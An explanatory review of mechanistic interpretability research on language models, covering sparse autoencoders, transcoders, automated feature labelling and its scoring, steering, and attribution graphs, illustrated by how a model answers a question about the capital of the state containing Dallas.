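# From feature explanations to circuit tracing: finding what a feature does inside a language model

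## What features, explanations and circuits are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the activity inside a network as well as its inputs and outputs. With language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, they often work in two stages. They first break the model's internal activity into units called features, many of which match a recognisable concept, and give each feature a short description. They then look for circuits, the chains of influence through which features act on one another and on the answer. Researchers can have a good description of a feature and still not know its place in any circuit.

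In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" during training. The output is the same either way, so we can only tell which happened by looking inside the model.

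### How a language model produces the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) likens it to a shared memory, because each layer adds to it without erasing what earlier layers wrote.

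Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions: it determines which earlier positions to draw on and what to copy from them. The MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time, using a wide bank of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function. In symbols, with *x* for the residual stream at one position:

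*x*_mid = *x*_in + Attention(*x*_in and earlier positions)

*x*_out = *x*_mid + MLP(*x*_mid)

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more likely next token. On the Dallas prompt, the relevant logits are those at the final word, "is", so attention has to move what the model has computed at "capital" and "Dallas" to that position.

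Each layer only adds to the state, so the final state equals the original embedding plus the sum of all the attention and MLP outputs. Researchers can therefore ask how much any one part contributed to "Austin", which would be much harder if each layer replaced the state it received.

### Why neurons make poor units

Neurons are difficult units to study because many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model stores concepts as directions and holds more of them than it has dimensions. This is possible because a space of *d* dimensions can fit many more than *d* directions that are almost at right angles to one another, even though only *d* can be exactly at right angles. With superposition, overlapping concepts interfere somewhat when they are active together, and each neuron takes part in many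 concepts.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. It cites work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which such neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own.

The practical argument for features does not depend on the cause. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment by Marks and colleagues on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small research model. About 100 sparse features accounted for most of the model's behaviour on the task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison slightly overstates the case for features, because the circuits that Marks and colleagues then interpreted were smaller and scored only 0.21 for faithfulness,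 on a scale where 1 means that the circuit alone recovers the model's full performance. The choice between features and neurons is also less settled than it was. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) build circuits from neurons, citing their own earlier results in which neuron circuits were about as sparse as feature circuits.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. Its encoder reads an activation vector *h* and computes an activation *z* for each of many thousands of features. Its decoder multiplies a fixed vector for each feature by that feature's activation and adds up the results, to rebuild *h* as closely as it can:

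*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total feature activation, which drives most features to zero on any given token, and λ sets the balance between the two. The result is a short list of active features in place of a dense vector. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when and how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which it contributes to the reconstruction when active.

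A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to reproduce a step of the model's computation rather than one of the model's states. The version that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* takes the input *x* of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output, so the first term of the loss becomes ‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖².

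To trace a circuit through an MLP layer, a researcher might measure how an SAE feature before the layer affects one after it. The link may not hold on other inputs, because it passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate a later feature. A test on one input cannot show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. When a transcoder replaces the MLP, part of the connection between two features is the same on every input, and researchers can read it off the weights.

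The gain does not seem to make the features much harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 SAE features from one layer of the model Pythia-410M and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The test was small, and the judges were the method's inventors.

SAEs learn to reproduce a model's representations, and transcoders learn to reproduce its computation. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a philosophical paper, calls it "initially tempting" to conclude that SAE features therefore capture the representations and transcoder features the computation. But transcoder features also activate on recognisable kinds of text, and researchers describe them in much the same way as SAE features. Transcoder features don't explain a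 computation by themselves, because someone still has to trace how they connect.

Much of the recent tracing work uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced for this purpose in *Circuit Tracing*. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains of features a researcher has to follow. The CLT Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

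### Labels and roles

A label is a short description in ordinary language of what a feature represents, such as "Texas". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how researchers label a transcoder feature. They look at the texts on which the feature is most active and the vocabulary tokens that its decoder vector most directly promotes and suppresses, and write down what these have in common. They often check the label by changing the feature's activation. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so in automated interpretability a language model writes and scores the labels.

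A feature's role in a computation on given prompts is what activates it and what it changes downstream. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that a description of a component's function should preferably cover both its causes and its effects, and that researchers should treat any description as a hypothesis until they have tested it.

We can therefore ask three questions about a "Texas" feature: which texts activate it, which outputs it promotes, and what it did when the model answered the question about Dallas.

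The text that activates a feature can differ from the output the feature promotes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. When they amplified it, the model's output moved towards war. These findings are consistent because the feature promotes "war" in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but a label based only on the activating text would leave war out. The difference also matters when researchers use features to control a model. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), features chosen because their activating text matched a concept were relatively ineffective at pushing the model's output towards it, and features chosen for their effect on the output worked significantly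 better.

A description of both sides summarizes many texts, and only a small part of it may matter on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Any sensible label for them would mention the word "digital" or its meaning, but on this prompt only the word's first letter mattered. In another of their examples, about the basketball player Michael Jordan, one of the features that carried information about him was more active on the word "synergy" than on his name, so its most natural label would have misled a reader.

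### The Dallas prompt as a circuit

Suppose a researcher records the model's activity on the Dallas prompt and finds an active feature labelled "Texas". Even if the label is accurate, the model could have reached "Austin" in different ways. "Dallas" may have activated the feature, which then raised the logit for "Austin". Or "Dallas" may have activated the feature only as a by-product, while the answer came from a memorised link that bypasses it. Both routes may also have operated together.

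To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know the connections. A circuit is a part of the model's full graph of computations. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges represent the influence of one node on another. Some circuits describe how a model handles a task, averaged over many examples, while others describe how it handles a single prompt. The main tool of circuit tracing is the attribution graph, which describes a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Each edge has a number that measures the direct effect of one node on another.

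When Lindsey and colleagues built such a graph for the Dallas prompt, they grouped related features by hand into "supernodes". The "Dallas" supernode fed the "Texas" supernode. "Texas" and a supernode for saying the name of a capital both fed "say Austin". A more direct path also ran from "Dallas" to the answer, so the graph contained both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. In a later report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind describe the same combination of a "Texas" step and shortcut paths in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker open model from Google.

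### Observing, attributing and intervening

Claims about features rest on three sorts of operation, and they do not carry equal weight.

Observing means recording which features are active on which texts, such as noting that a "Texas" feature is active on a particular text. This produces correlations. Sharkey and colleagues note that people can find plausible patterns in the top-activating examples of arbitrarily picked directions, and that the same direction can seem to mean different things depending on which dataset the examples come from. Sawant and Krejčí write that detecting information inside a representation does not explain how the model uses it to produce an output.

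Attribution means calculating how much one unit contributed to another, using the model's weights and its activity on a given input, without changing anything in the run. The edges of the Dallas graph are attributions, and they supply the direction and strength of influence that a list of active features lacks. Attribution methods generally rely on simplifications. Many treat the network as if it were linear around the current input, and the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues describe a replacement model in which transcoder features stand in for the MLP layers. The same Anthropic team built the Dallas graph and presents such graphs as hypotheses about the original model.

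Intervening means changing something while the model runs and watching what happens. In the form called activation patching, which Barez and colleagues define for any set of components *S*, the researcher overwrites the activations of *S* with values from elsewhere, often from a run on a different prompt, and computes

effect of *S* = *M*(normal run) − *M*(run with *S* overwritten)

where *M* is some score of the output, for instance the gap between the logits of two rival answers. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". Patching activations from the Italian prompt into the French one locates the components responsible for the difference between "Paris" and "Rome". It is blind to whatever the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

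Lindsey and colleagues first intervened on the Dallas prompt by inhibiting each group of features, setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal value. When they inhibited "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "capital", the features for naming a capital weakened and "Texas" stayed largely the same. They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, identified the features for California, and substituted them for the "Texas" features in the original run. The model answered "Sacramento".

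That swap is the strongest piece of evidence that the "Texas" features do what the graph suggests, since changing a by-product would not have redirected the answer to the matching capital. However, interventions can force activations to values that the model would never reach in normal use. Two routes also lead to the same answer here, so if the swap had not changed the output, that would not have shown that the "Texas" features played no part in the answer, because the shortcut might have made up for them.

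### Where the joining of labels and circuits stands

Research on labels and research on circuits have developed largely in parallel. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent, a language model equipped with tools, that proposes a label for a feature, tests it on fresh prompts and revises it. The tests mostly concern what activates the feature. The agent can also intervene on the feature, but by default the result doesn't affect the choice of label. The paper, from May 2026, ends by describing closer integration with circuit-level methods as a natural extension. These methods trace "not just what a feature represents but how it participates in model computation".

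People who trace circuits also need feature descriptions, because a graph with hundreds of nodes is of little use without them. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. More recently, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model the descriptions of a graph's features and asked it to group the features. For 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, it recovered a group for the intermediate step, the counterpart of "Texas". This is encouraging, but the capitals task is one of the best understood examples in the field, and grouping descriptions sensibly doesn't test what the features do.

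Several kinds of work provide evidence on what features do. Some researchers study one feature at a time, collecting the text that activates it and steering the model with it. Others use an attribution graph to trace how the model processes a single prompt, or examine the weights and attention layers for connections that one prompt's graph leaves out. Case studies have found mechanisms that nobody had guessed from the labels. Perturbation experiments test whether the traced roles hold in the original model, and comparisons with known mechanisms and rival units test whether the graph reflects the model's own steps or an artefact of the tool. The newest studies use language models for parts of this work, first to describe features by their roles and then, in a few early systems, to trace circuits.

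## Evidence from one feature at a time: activating text and steering

The most direct way to study a feature is to examine it alone, by collecting text that activates it and by steering, which means changing its activation while the model runs. Language models now do most of this work, and they generate many of the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features.

### The standard labelling procedure

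*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure at OpenAI and applied it to the neurons of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote an explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on other text. An explanation scored higher when the predictions were closer to the real activations.

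When OpenAI released explanations for every neuron in GPT-2, it acknowledged that most scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation using the neuron's activations on them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023), an outside evaluation, tested each explanation both as a claim about which texts activate the neuron and as a claim about what the neuron causes. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts that the explanations named.

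Researchers who label SAE features follow much the same steps:

1. They run a large body of text through the model and record how strongly the feature activates on each token.
2. They show a language model some passages on which the feature was active, usually the strongest ones, and ask it to describe the pattern.
3. They give the description to a scorer, which is a further call to a language model, and check whether it can use the description to tell where the feature activates in passages it has not seen.

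*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) defines two widely used scores for the last step. In detection, the scorer reads passages and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The two tests catch different mistakes. For example, suppose a feature activates on "so" only in the phrase "so far". The label "the word 'so'" would do well at fuzzing, because the marked token is "so", but badly at detection, because "so" also appears in many passages that don't activate the feature.

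Both scores depend on a sample of existing passages and reveal little about whether the feature activates reliably on new text of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1 mini a feature's activating passages, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. Most of the 2,061 features they tested in Gemma-2-2B did well on this test. But among the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 activated on no more than half of the new passages and 23 on no more than a fifth. People who judged the new passages blind found 79% of the failed ones indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% of those that had activated the feature, so poor imitation does not explain the failures.

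So a feature with a good label such as "harmful requests" may stay inactive on many harmful requests. About 6% of the interpretable features were like this, but Tian and colleagues had first filtered out rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

### Agents that test their own labels

A one-shot label depends on whichever passages the labelling model was given. Labelling agents can go beyond those passages by writing their own text to test a label.

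*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among several roles, all performed by GPT-5. An explainer reads the ten passages that activate the feature most and proposes several explanations. For each explanation, a designer writes a sentence that should activate the feature if the explanation is right. The system runs the sentence through the model being studied and measures the feature's activation. The agent then accepts the explanation if it predicted the result, rejects it if it keeps failing, or refines it if it is partly right. If the result flatly contradicts the explanation, the agent can also keep the explanation for another round and try a different sentence. At the end, the agent combines the accepted explanations into one description, which may list several unrelated patterns.

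One feature in Qwen3-4B had a Neuronpedia label about English contractions ending in "n't". The agent tested "won't" and "don't", measured no activation, and concluded that the feature detects only the ending of "can't". The label fitted the examples but was too broad.

Han and colleagues compared their labels with Neuronpedia's on three models, with GPT-5 writing both sets of labels. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from a label that activate the feature to at least half of its highest recorded level. It was higher for their labels at every layer tested, by between 0.11 and 0.55. At layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, it was 0.67, compared with 0.12 for Neuronpedia's labels. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between the feature's real activations and those a language model predicts from the label. It was higher for their labels by at most 0.18, and at one layer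 of Qwen3-4B it was no higher.

The larger gain is on a test that involves writing sentences meant to activate the feature, which closely resembles what the agent does while refining its labels. The study also covered only ten features per layer, or about 120 in total. Han and colleagues describe generative accuracy as a test of "causal validity", but it measures only the text's effect on the feature, not the feature's effect on the model's output.

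Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent uses a similar loop. For each candidate label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that should not. It then runs the prompts through a Gemma-2 model and scores the label on seven metrics.

| Metric | How InterpAgent computes it |
|---|---|
| Detection | A language model uses the label to guess which of ten prompts activate the feature |
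| Fuzzing | A language model judges whether highlighted tokens are the ones responsible under the label |
| Surprisal | A language model rates how well each prompt fits the label; the score compares activating prompts with controls |
| Embedding similarity | A sentence-embedding model measures whether the label is closer in meaning to activating prompts than to controls |
| Judge coherence | A language model rates, from 0 to 10, how well the label fits the top examples |
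| *p*-value | A *t*-test checks whether activations are higher on activating prompts than on controls |
| Cohen's *d* | The difference between those activations, in standard deviations |

The agent ranks the competing labels on each metric and averages the ranks. It then looks at where the best labels are weakest and writes new ones to fix the problem. Poor detection, for example, suggests that a label is too broad. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

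In one case, the one-shot label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. It did not mention that the text was informal French, which all four revised labels included.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando then counted how often one of the refined labels ranked above the one-shot label. This happened for about 64% of 1,600 features when GPT-4o mini generated the labels, 79% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet.

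These win rates are weaker evidence than they look. The one-shot label competed against up to four refined labels. With four, a refined label would win 80% of the time by chance if all five labels were equally good and independent. If the refined labels were near copies of one another, the chance figure would be closer to 50%. Gemini's wins at one layer were split almost evenly, with 20.5% for the one-shot label and between 17.5% and 24.5% for each round of refinement. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label won more often than the label from any single round.

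The metrics are noisy too. Two of the refined labels for the French feature had nearly the same wording but Cohen's *d* values of 1.39 and −0.72, probably because the agent writes a separate set of test prompts for each label. InterpAgent's fuzzing score, as the paper defines it, is the share of randomly highlighted tokens that a language model accepts as responsible for the activation. Paulo and colleagues use a more meaningful test, in which the scorer has to distinguish correctly highlighted tokens from incorrectly highlighted ones. The French example is better evidence for refinement than the win rates are.

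### A study in which the agent brought no gain

In the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne first studied how one-shot labels go wrong. They used Delphi, a standard labelling library from the research group EleutherAI, to label the first 50 features of an SAE on Gemma-2-2B. They checked each label against five criteria, which included covering most of the feature's activations, having clear boundaries and stating any clear effect on the output.

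Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input text when the feature was better explained by the output it promotes. Three were unreadable, including an 89-word label for a feature that a human described in 14 words. The remaining two were wrong, including one that described "short substrings" for a feature that activates on tokens ending in "u".

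They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to build an agent to fix these problems. The agent could sample passages across the full range of activation strengths, look up the tokens a feature promotes, write text meant to disprove its own hypothesis, steer the model and score its drafts. They also asked human interpretability experts to describe features using Neuronpedia, with prompt testing and steering. The average scores for the 27 features that all three methods labelled were as follows.

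| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The agent scored about as well as Delphi, and the humans scored much worse than either. Parkhamchuk and Payne still judged the human descriptions best by their own criteria, and they attribute the low scores to the scoring method. A feature's strongest activations often look clean, but weaker ones make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier. A careful description covers those too, so it needs qualifications, which make it harder for a language model to apply as a yes-or-no rule. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the human description, which also mentioned "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

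Descriptions of a feature's output scored poorly for a similar reason. Detection requires predicting which passages activate the feature, and knowing what the feature promotes doesn't help much with that. For example, one expert wrote that a feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This description scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the feature's input scored 85.5%.

This is also why the agent seldom used steering, even though Parkhamchuk and Payne had added it for these features. Steering could show what a feature does to the output, but reporting the result did not raise the detection or fuzzing score, so the agent learned to spend its effort elsewhere. In one run it tested four theories about a feature, then tried 45 rewordings of its answer for a gain of about 2%. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the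 agent and Delphi.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores have a ceiling because many SAE features have no clean one-sentence description, though they call their evidence weak. Part of that evidence is that the best score from any method averaged 91.6% for the five features whose activations were most concentrated on a single token, but 76.7% for the five most diffuse. In the "so far" case, however, the problem was the test. The result is hard to explain by the quality of the feature, since the short label scored almost perfectly.

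### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The scoring methods probably explain more of the difference in results than the features do, since all three studies used SAEs trained on Gemma-2 models, though Han and colleagues tested other models as well. Han and colleagues asked a language model to write text from the label, which favours a narrow description. A model given the label "can't" will write "can't" and activate the feature, while a model given the label "contractions" may write "won't" and fail to activate it. Detection favours a label that is easy to apply to a mixed set of passages, so the same careful label could score better on one test and worse on the other.

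The comparisons also differ. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared average scores on Delphi's own tests, with one final label per method. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando counted how often the best of several refined labels beat a one-shot label from the same model. The labelling model may also have mattered, since refined labels won more often with the stronger models in InterpAgent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in label scores to choices in the labelling and scoring pipeline, which fits this pattern.

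Agents can correct particular labels, as the "can't" and French cases show, but we don't yet know whether they produce better labels on average. They also cost more. With GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent cost about $0.006 per feature, roughly 30 times as much as a single attempt, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70.

### Describing what a feature promotes

Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they looked at are better explained by their output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already developed two cheap ways of describing that side of a feature. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's vector *v* by the matrix *W*_U that the model uses to turn its final state into logits:

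*w* = *W*_U LayerNorm(*v*)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. The largest entries of *w* belong to the tokens the feature most directly promotes, and the smallest to those it suppresses. Computing *w* takes a single matrix multiplication, but it ignores anything later layers do with the feature. The second method, TokenChange, includes those layers. It runs the model on 32 random passages, runs it again with the feature held at a high activation, and averages the change in each token's logit. In both methods, a language model then writes a description from the list of tokens.

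To test a description against the output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered the model with the feature while it continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two random features and asked a language model which of the three sets of text matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. Descriptions based on activating text usually did worse on this test than descriptions based on the output, but better on a test of the input, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 points. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. With the best combinations, the judging model chose the right text only about 66% of the time for features in the residual stream and 45% to 50% for features in MLP layers.

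They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. In 41 cases the descriptions were similar. In 23 the output description was a more general version of the input one, and in another 23 the two covered different aspects that made sense together. In the remaining 13 the descriptions had no clear connection.

Output descriptions can also help researchers find activating text. Some SAE features look "dead" because nothing in the collected text activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from the output descriptions and tokens of such features, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. The features they activated had looked dead only because of the choice of text. Most of the successful prompts contained just one ordinary token.

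### Joining the input and the output

Separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what it promotes leave out how the two are connected. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that describes all three. In the paper's example, a feature activates on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". Calling it a cat feature or an affection feature would leave out either its effect or its trigger, so the description includes both and adds that the feature links mentions of cats to affectionate language.

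Each part has its own score. For the input, a language model writes some prompts that fit the description and others that fall just outside it. Act is the share of the first group that activates the feature, and Bnd is the share of the second group that leaves it inactive. The Input score is their harmonic mean:

*S*_in = 2 × Act × Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

A description that is too broad gets a low Bnd, and one that misses the trigger gets a low Act. Either low value sharply reduces the score.

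To test the output description, the agent changes the feature's activation in text that already activates it and records how the logits change. The Output score rises for promoted tokens that the description covers and falls for suppressed tokens that it wrongly includes. In the cat example, "affectionate words" would score well for covering "cute" and "lovely", while a description broad enough to include "fierce" would lose points if the feature suppressed that word. For the third score, a language model sees the evidence from both the input and the output and rates the connection from 1 to 5. The agent revises whichever part fails, for up to ten rounds.

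On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, DAFI had an Input score of 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for Han and colleagues' agent. Its Output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. This lead is partly due to the design of the comparison, because DAFI revises its descriptions against the same scores that are used to rank them, while TokenChange makes one attempt. Liu and colleagues also gave the same targets to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with no budget limit. On 25 features, it had a higher Input score (94.0%) and a lower Output score (54.8%) than DAFI, and used about 17 times as many tokens. The system's ratings of the connection are fairly reliable, since two researchers who rated 40 features without seeing the scores agreed with its pass or fail decisions more than 90% of the time.

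Liu and colleagues then compared the input and output descriptions of 215 features for which both had passed. A feature that activates on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" counts as having the same meaning in both descriptions. In 70.7% of the features, the two meanings differed. Most of these (63.7% of the total) had a recognisable connection between the meanings, which the researchers call a "shift". For example, one feature activates on text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. In the other 7% of the total, the evidence did not establish a connection. One such feature activates on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

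The exact percentage depends on how different two concepts must be to count as a shift. Some of the shifts are small. For example, one feature activates on legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "enacted", which another reader might count as the same concept. Liu and colleagues assigned the categories themselves, with help from a language model. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues, using different methods, found similar descriptions in only 41% of their sample, so mismatches between what activates a feature and what it promotes seem to be common.

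### Whether activation predicts the effect of an intervention

Researchers often choose features by how closely their activation tracks some behaviour, and then steer or remove those features to change the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why this can fail. Suppose two features are always active together and equally strongly, but the model's output depends only on the second. The first feature will track the output perfectly across ordinary prompts, but changing it alone will not affect the output.

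Their general argument is that ordinary prompts only show how the model behaves for the combinations of activity that those prompts produce. An intervention usually pushes the model somewhere else. Two models could behave identically on every prompt in a sample and still respond differently to the push, so no score based on that sample could settle what the push will do. For a small change Δ to the activations *h*, the effect on an output *F* is approximately

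effect ≈ Δ · ∇*F*(*h*)

where ∇*F*(*h*) is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the activations on that prompt. Calculating it takes one backward pass through the model.

Guo and colleagues tested this on four models and up to eleven tasks. They removed one feature at a time and tried to predict whether the output score would go up or down. The gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of the cases in which the output changed. A linear probe, which extrapolates from how activation and output vary together across prompts, was correct in only 17% to 35%. The probe scored below the 50% expected from guessing because it often predicted no change, which counted as a miss. It used only the final token of the prompt, and many of the features were active only at earlier tokens.

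One example, picked afterwards as an illustration, uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical method had ranked first for the task barely changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. The gradient predicted both results, but it is reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's highest recorded activation, the prediction was off by more than half for most features.

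Tan, He and colleagues (2026) found the same gap when they tested AI agents in *SAEScientist-Bench*. In each of 20 tasks, they gave ten agents a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and asked each agent to find the best matching feature among the 131,072 in an SAE on Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents could write test texts and see which features activated on them, but they had no steering tool. Tan and colleagues then scored each chosen feature on how well its activation separated the concept from similar text and on how strongly steering with it brought the concept into the model's answers.

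The best agent score for separating texts was 92.91 out of 100, close to the 98.92 for the reference features that experts had selected. The agents had only activation evidence to go on, and on steering the best agent reached 31.47, little more than half the 57.75 for the experts' features. The steering comparison may slightly favor the experts, because at least one of their features came from a public list of steering presets.

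Some agents designed good tests, but some of them misread the results. While looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that activated strongly on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw strong activation on both, concluded that the candidate detected the letters "cat", and rejected it. GLM-5.2's candidate for a clinical symptoms feature activated strongly on a medical history containing no symptoms, but GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible and submitted the feature.

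Activation strength did not reliably predict steering performance either. In the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that activated fairly weakly and ranked far below the expert's feature on ordinary Portuguese text. That feature scored 88.8 on steering, slightly above the expert's 85.0.

### What happens between the two ends

A description can be right about which text activates a feature and how the feature changes the output, yet leave out the steps in between. The tourism feature that Liu and colleagues studied is at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and at least a dozen more layers run before the model produces an output. Raising the feature makes "Malibu" more likely, but the effect may pass through later features for beaches, California or holiday resorts, and the route may change from one prompt to the next. Similarly, a list of tourism texts that activate the feature does not show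 which earlier features activated it on a particular prompt.

Steering also doesn't show that the feature mattered on that prompt, because it often sets the activation higher than the text would. Removing the feature on the prompt itself is a better test. Guo and colleagues used it to find the feature that was suppressing "Turkish". Removal measures one feature's total effect, which can still mislead if several features work together. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, kept and removed different combinations of the 16 most active features on a prompt. Adding up the features' separate effects explained most of the variation in many settings, but allowing for interactions between pairs gave better predictions in all 18 combinations of model and task that they compared. A total effect also doesn't identify the later features that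 carried it. To find those, a researcher has to measure the connections between features on that prompt.

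## Evidence from tracing one prompt: how an attribution graph is computed

Researchers use an attribution graph to find out which features activated "Texas" on the Dallas prompt and which later features "Texas" affected. The graph gives a number for every connection between features on that prompt. These numbers are exact for a modified copy of the model, so their usefulness depends on how closely the copy resembles the original.

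### Two earlier kinds of feature circuit

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits out of SAE features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and treated each active feature as a node. The SAEs left between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so the circuits also had nodes for the reconstruction errors.

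To find the features that mattered, they compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", which call for "is" and "are". Patching each feature from one prompt into the other would take a separate run for every feature, so they used gradients to estimate how far the model's preference between the two verbs would shift:

shift ≈ ∇*m* · (*a*_other − *a*_original)

Here *m* is the score for the preference, *a* is the feature's activation, and ∇*m* is the gradient, which one backward pass computes for every feature. In practice they used a slower but more accurate version, which takes the gradient at ten points between the two activations.

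The edges in these circuits are gradient estimates too, so a link that passes through an MLP layer may not hold on other inputs. The researcher also has to prepare suitable prompts and choose a score in advance.

Dunefsky and colleagues avoided the problem with MLP layers by using transcoders. For two transcoder features at the same token position, they calculated the earlier one's contribution to the later one as

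contribution = activation of earlier feature × (its decoder vector · later feature's encoder vector)

Only the activation depends on the prompt. To trace a circuit, they started from one feature, found the earlier features that contributed most to it, kept the strongest, and repeated the search from each of those. The search can miss a group of features that are individually weak but important together. The circuits also had no error nodes, so a reader could not see how much of the computation was missing.

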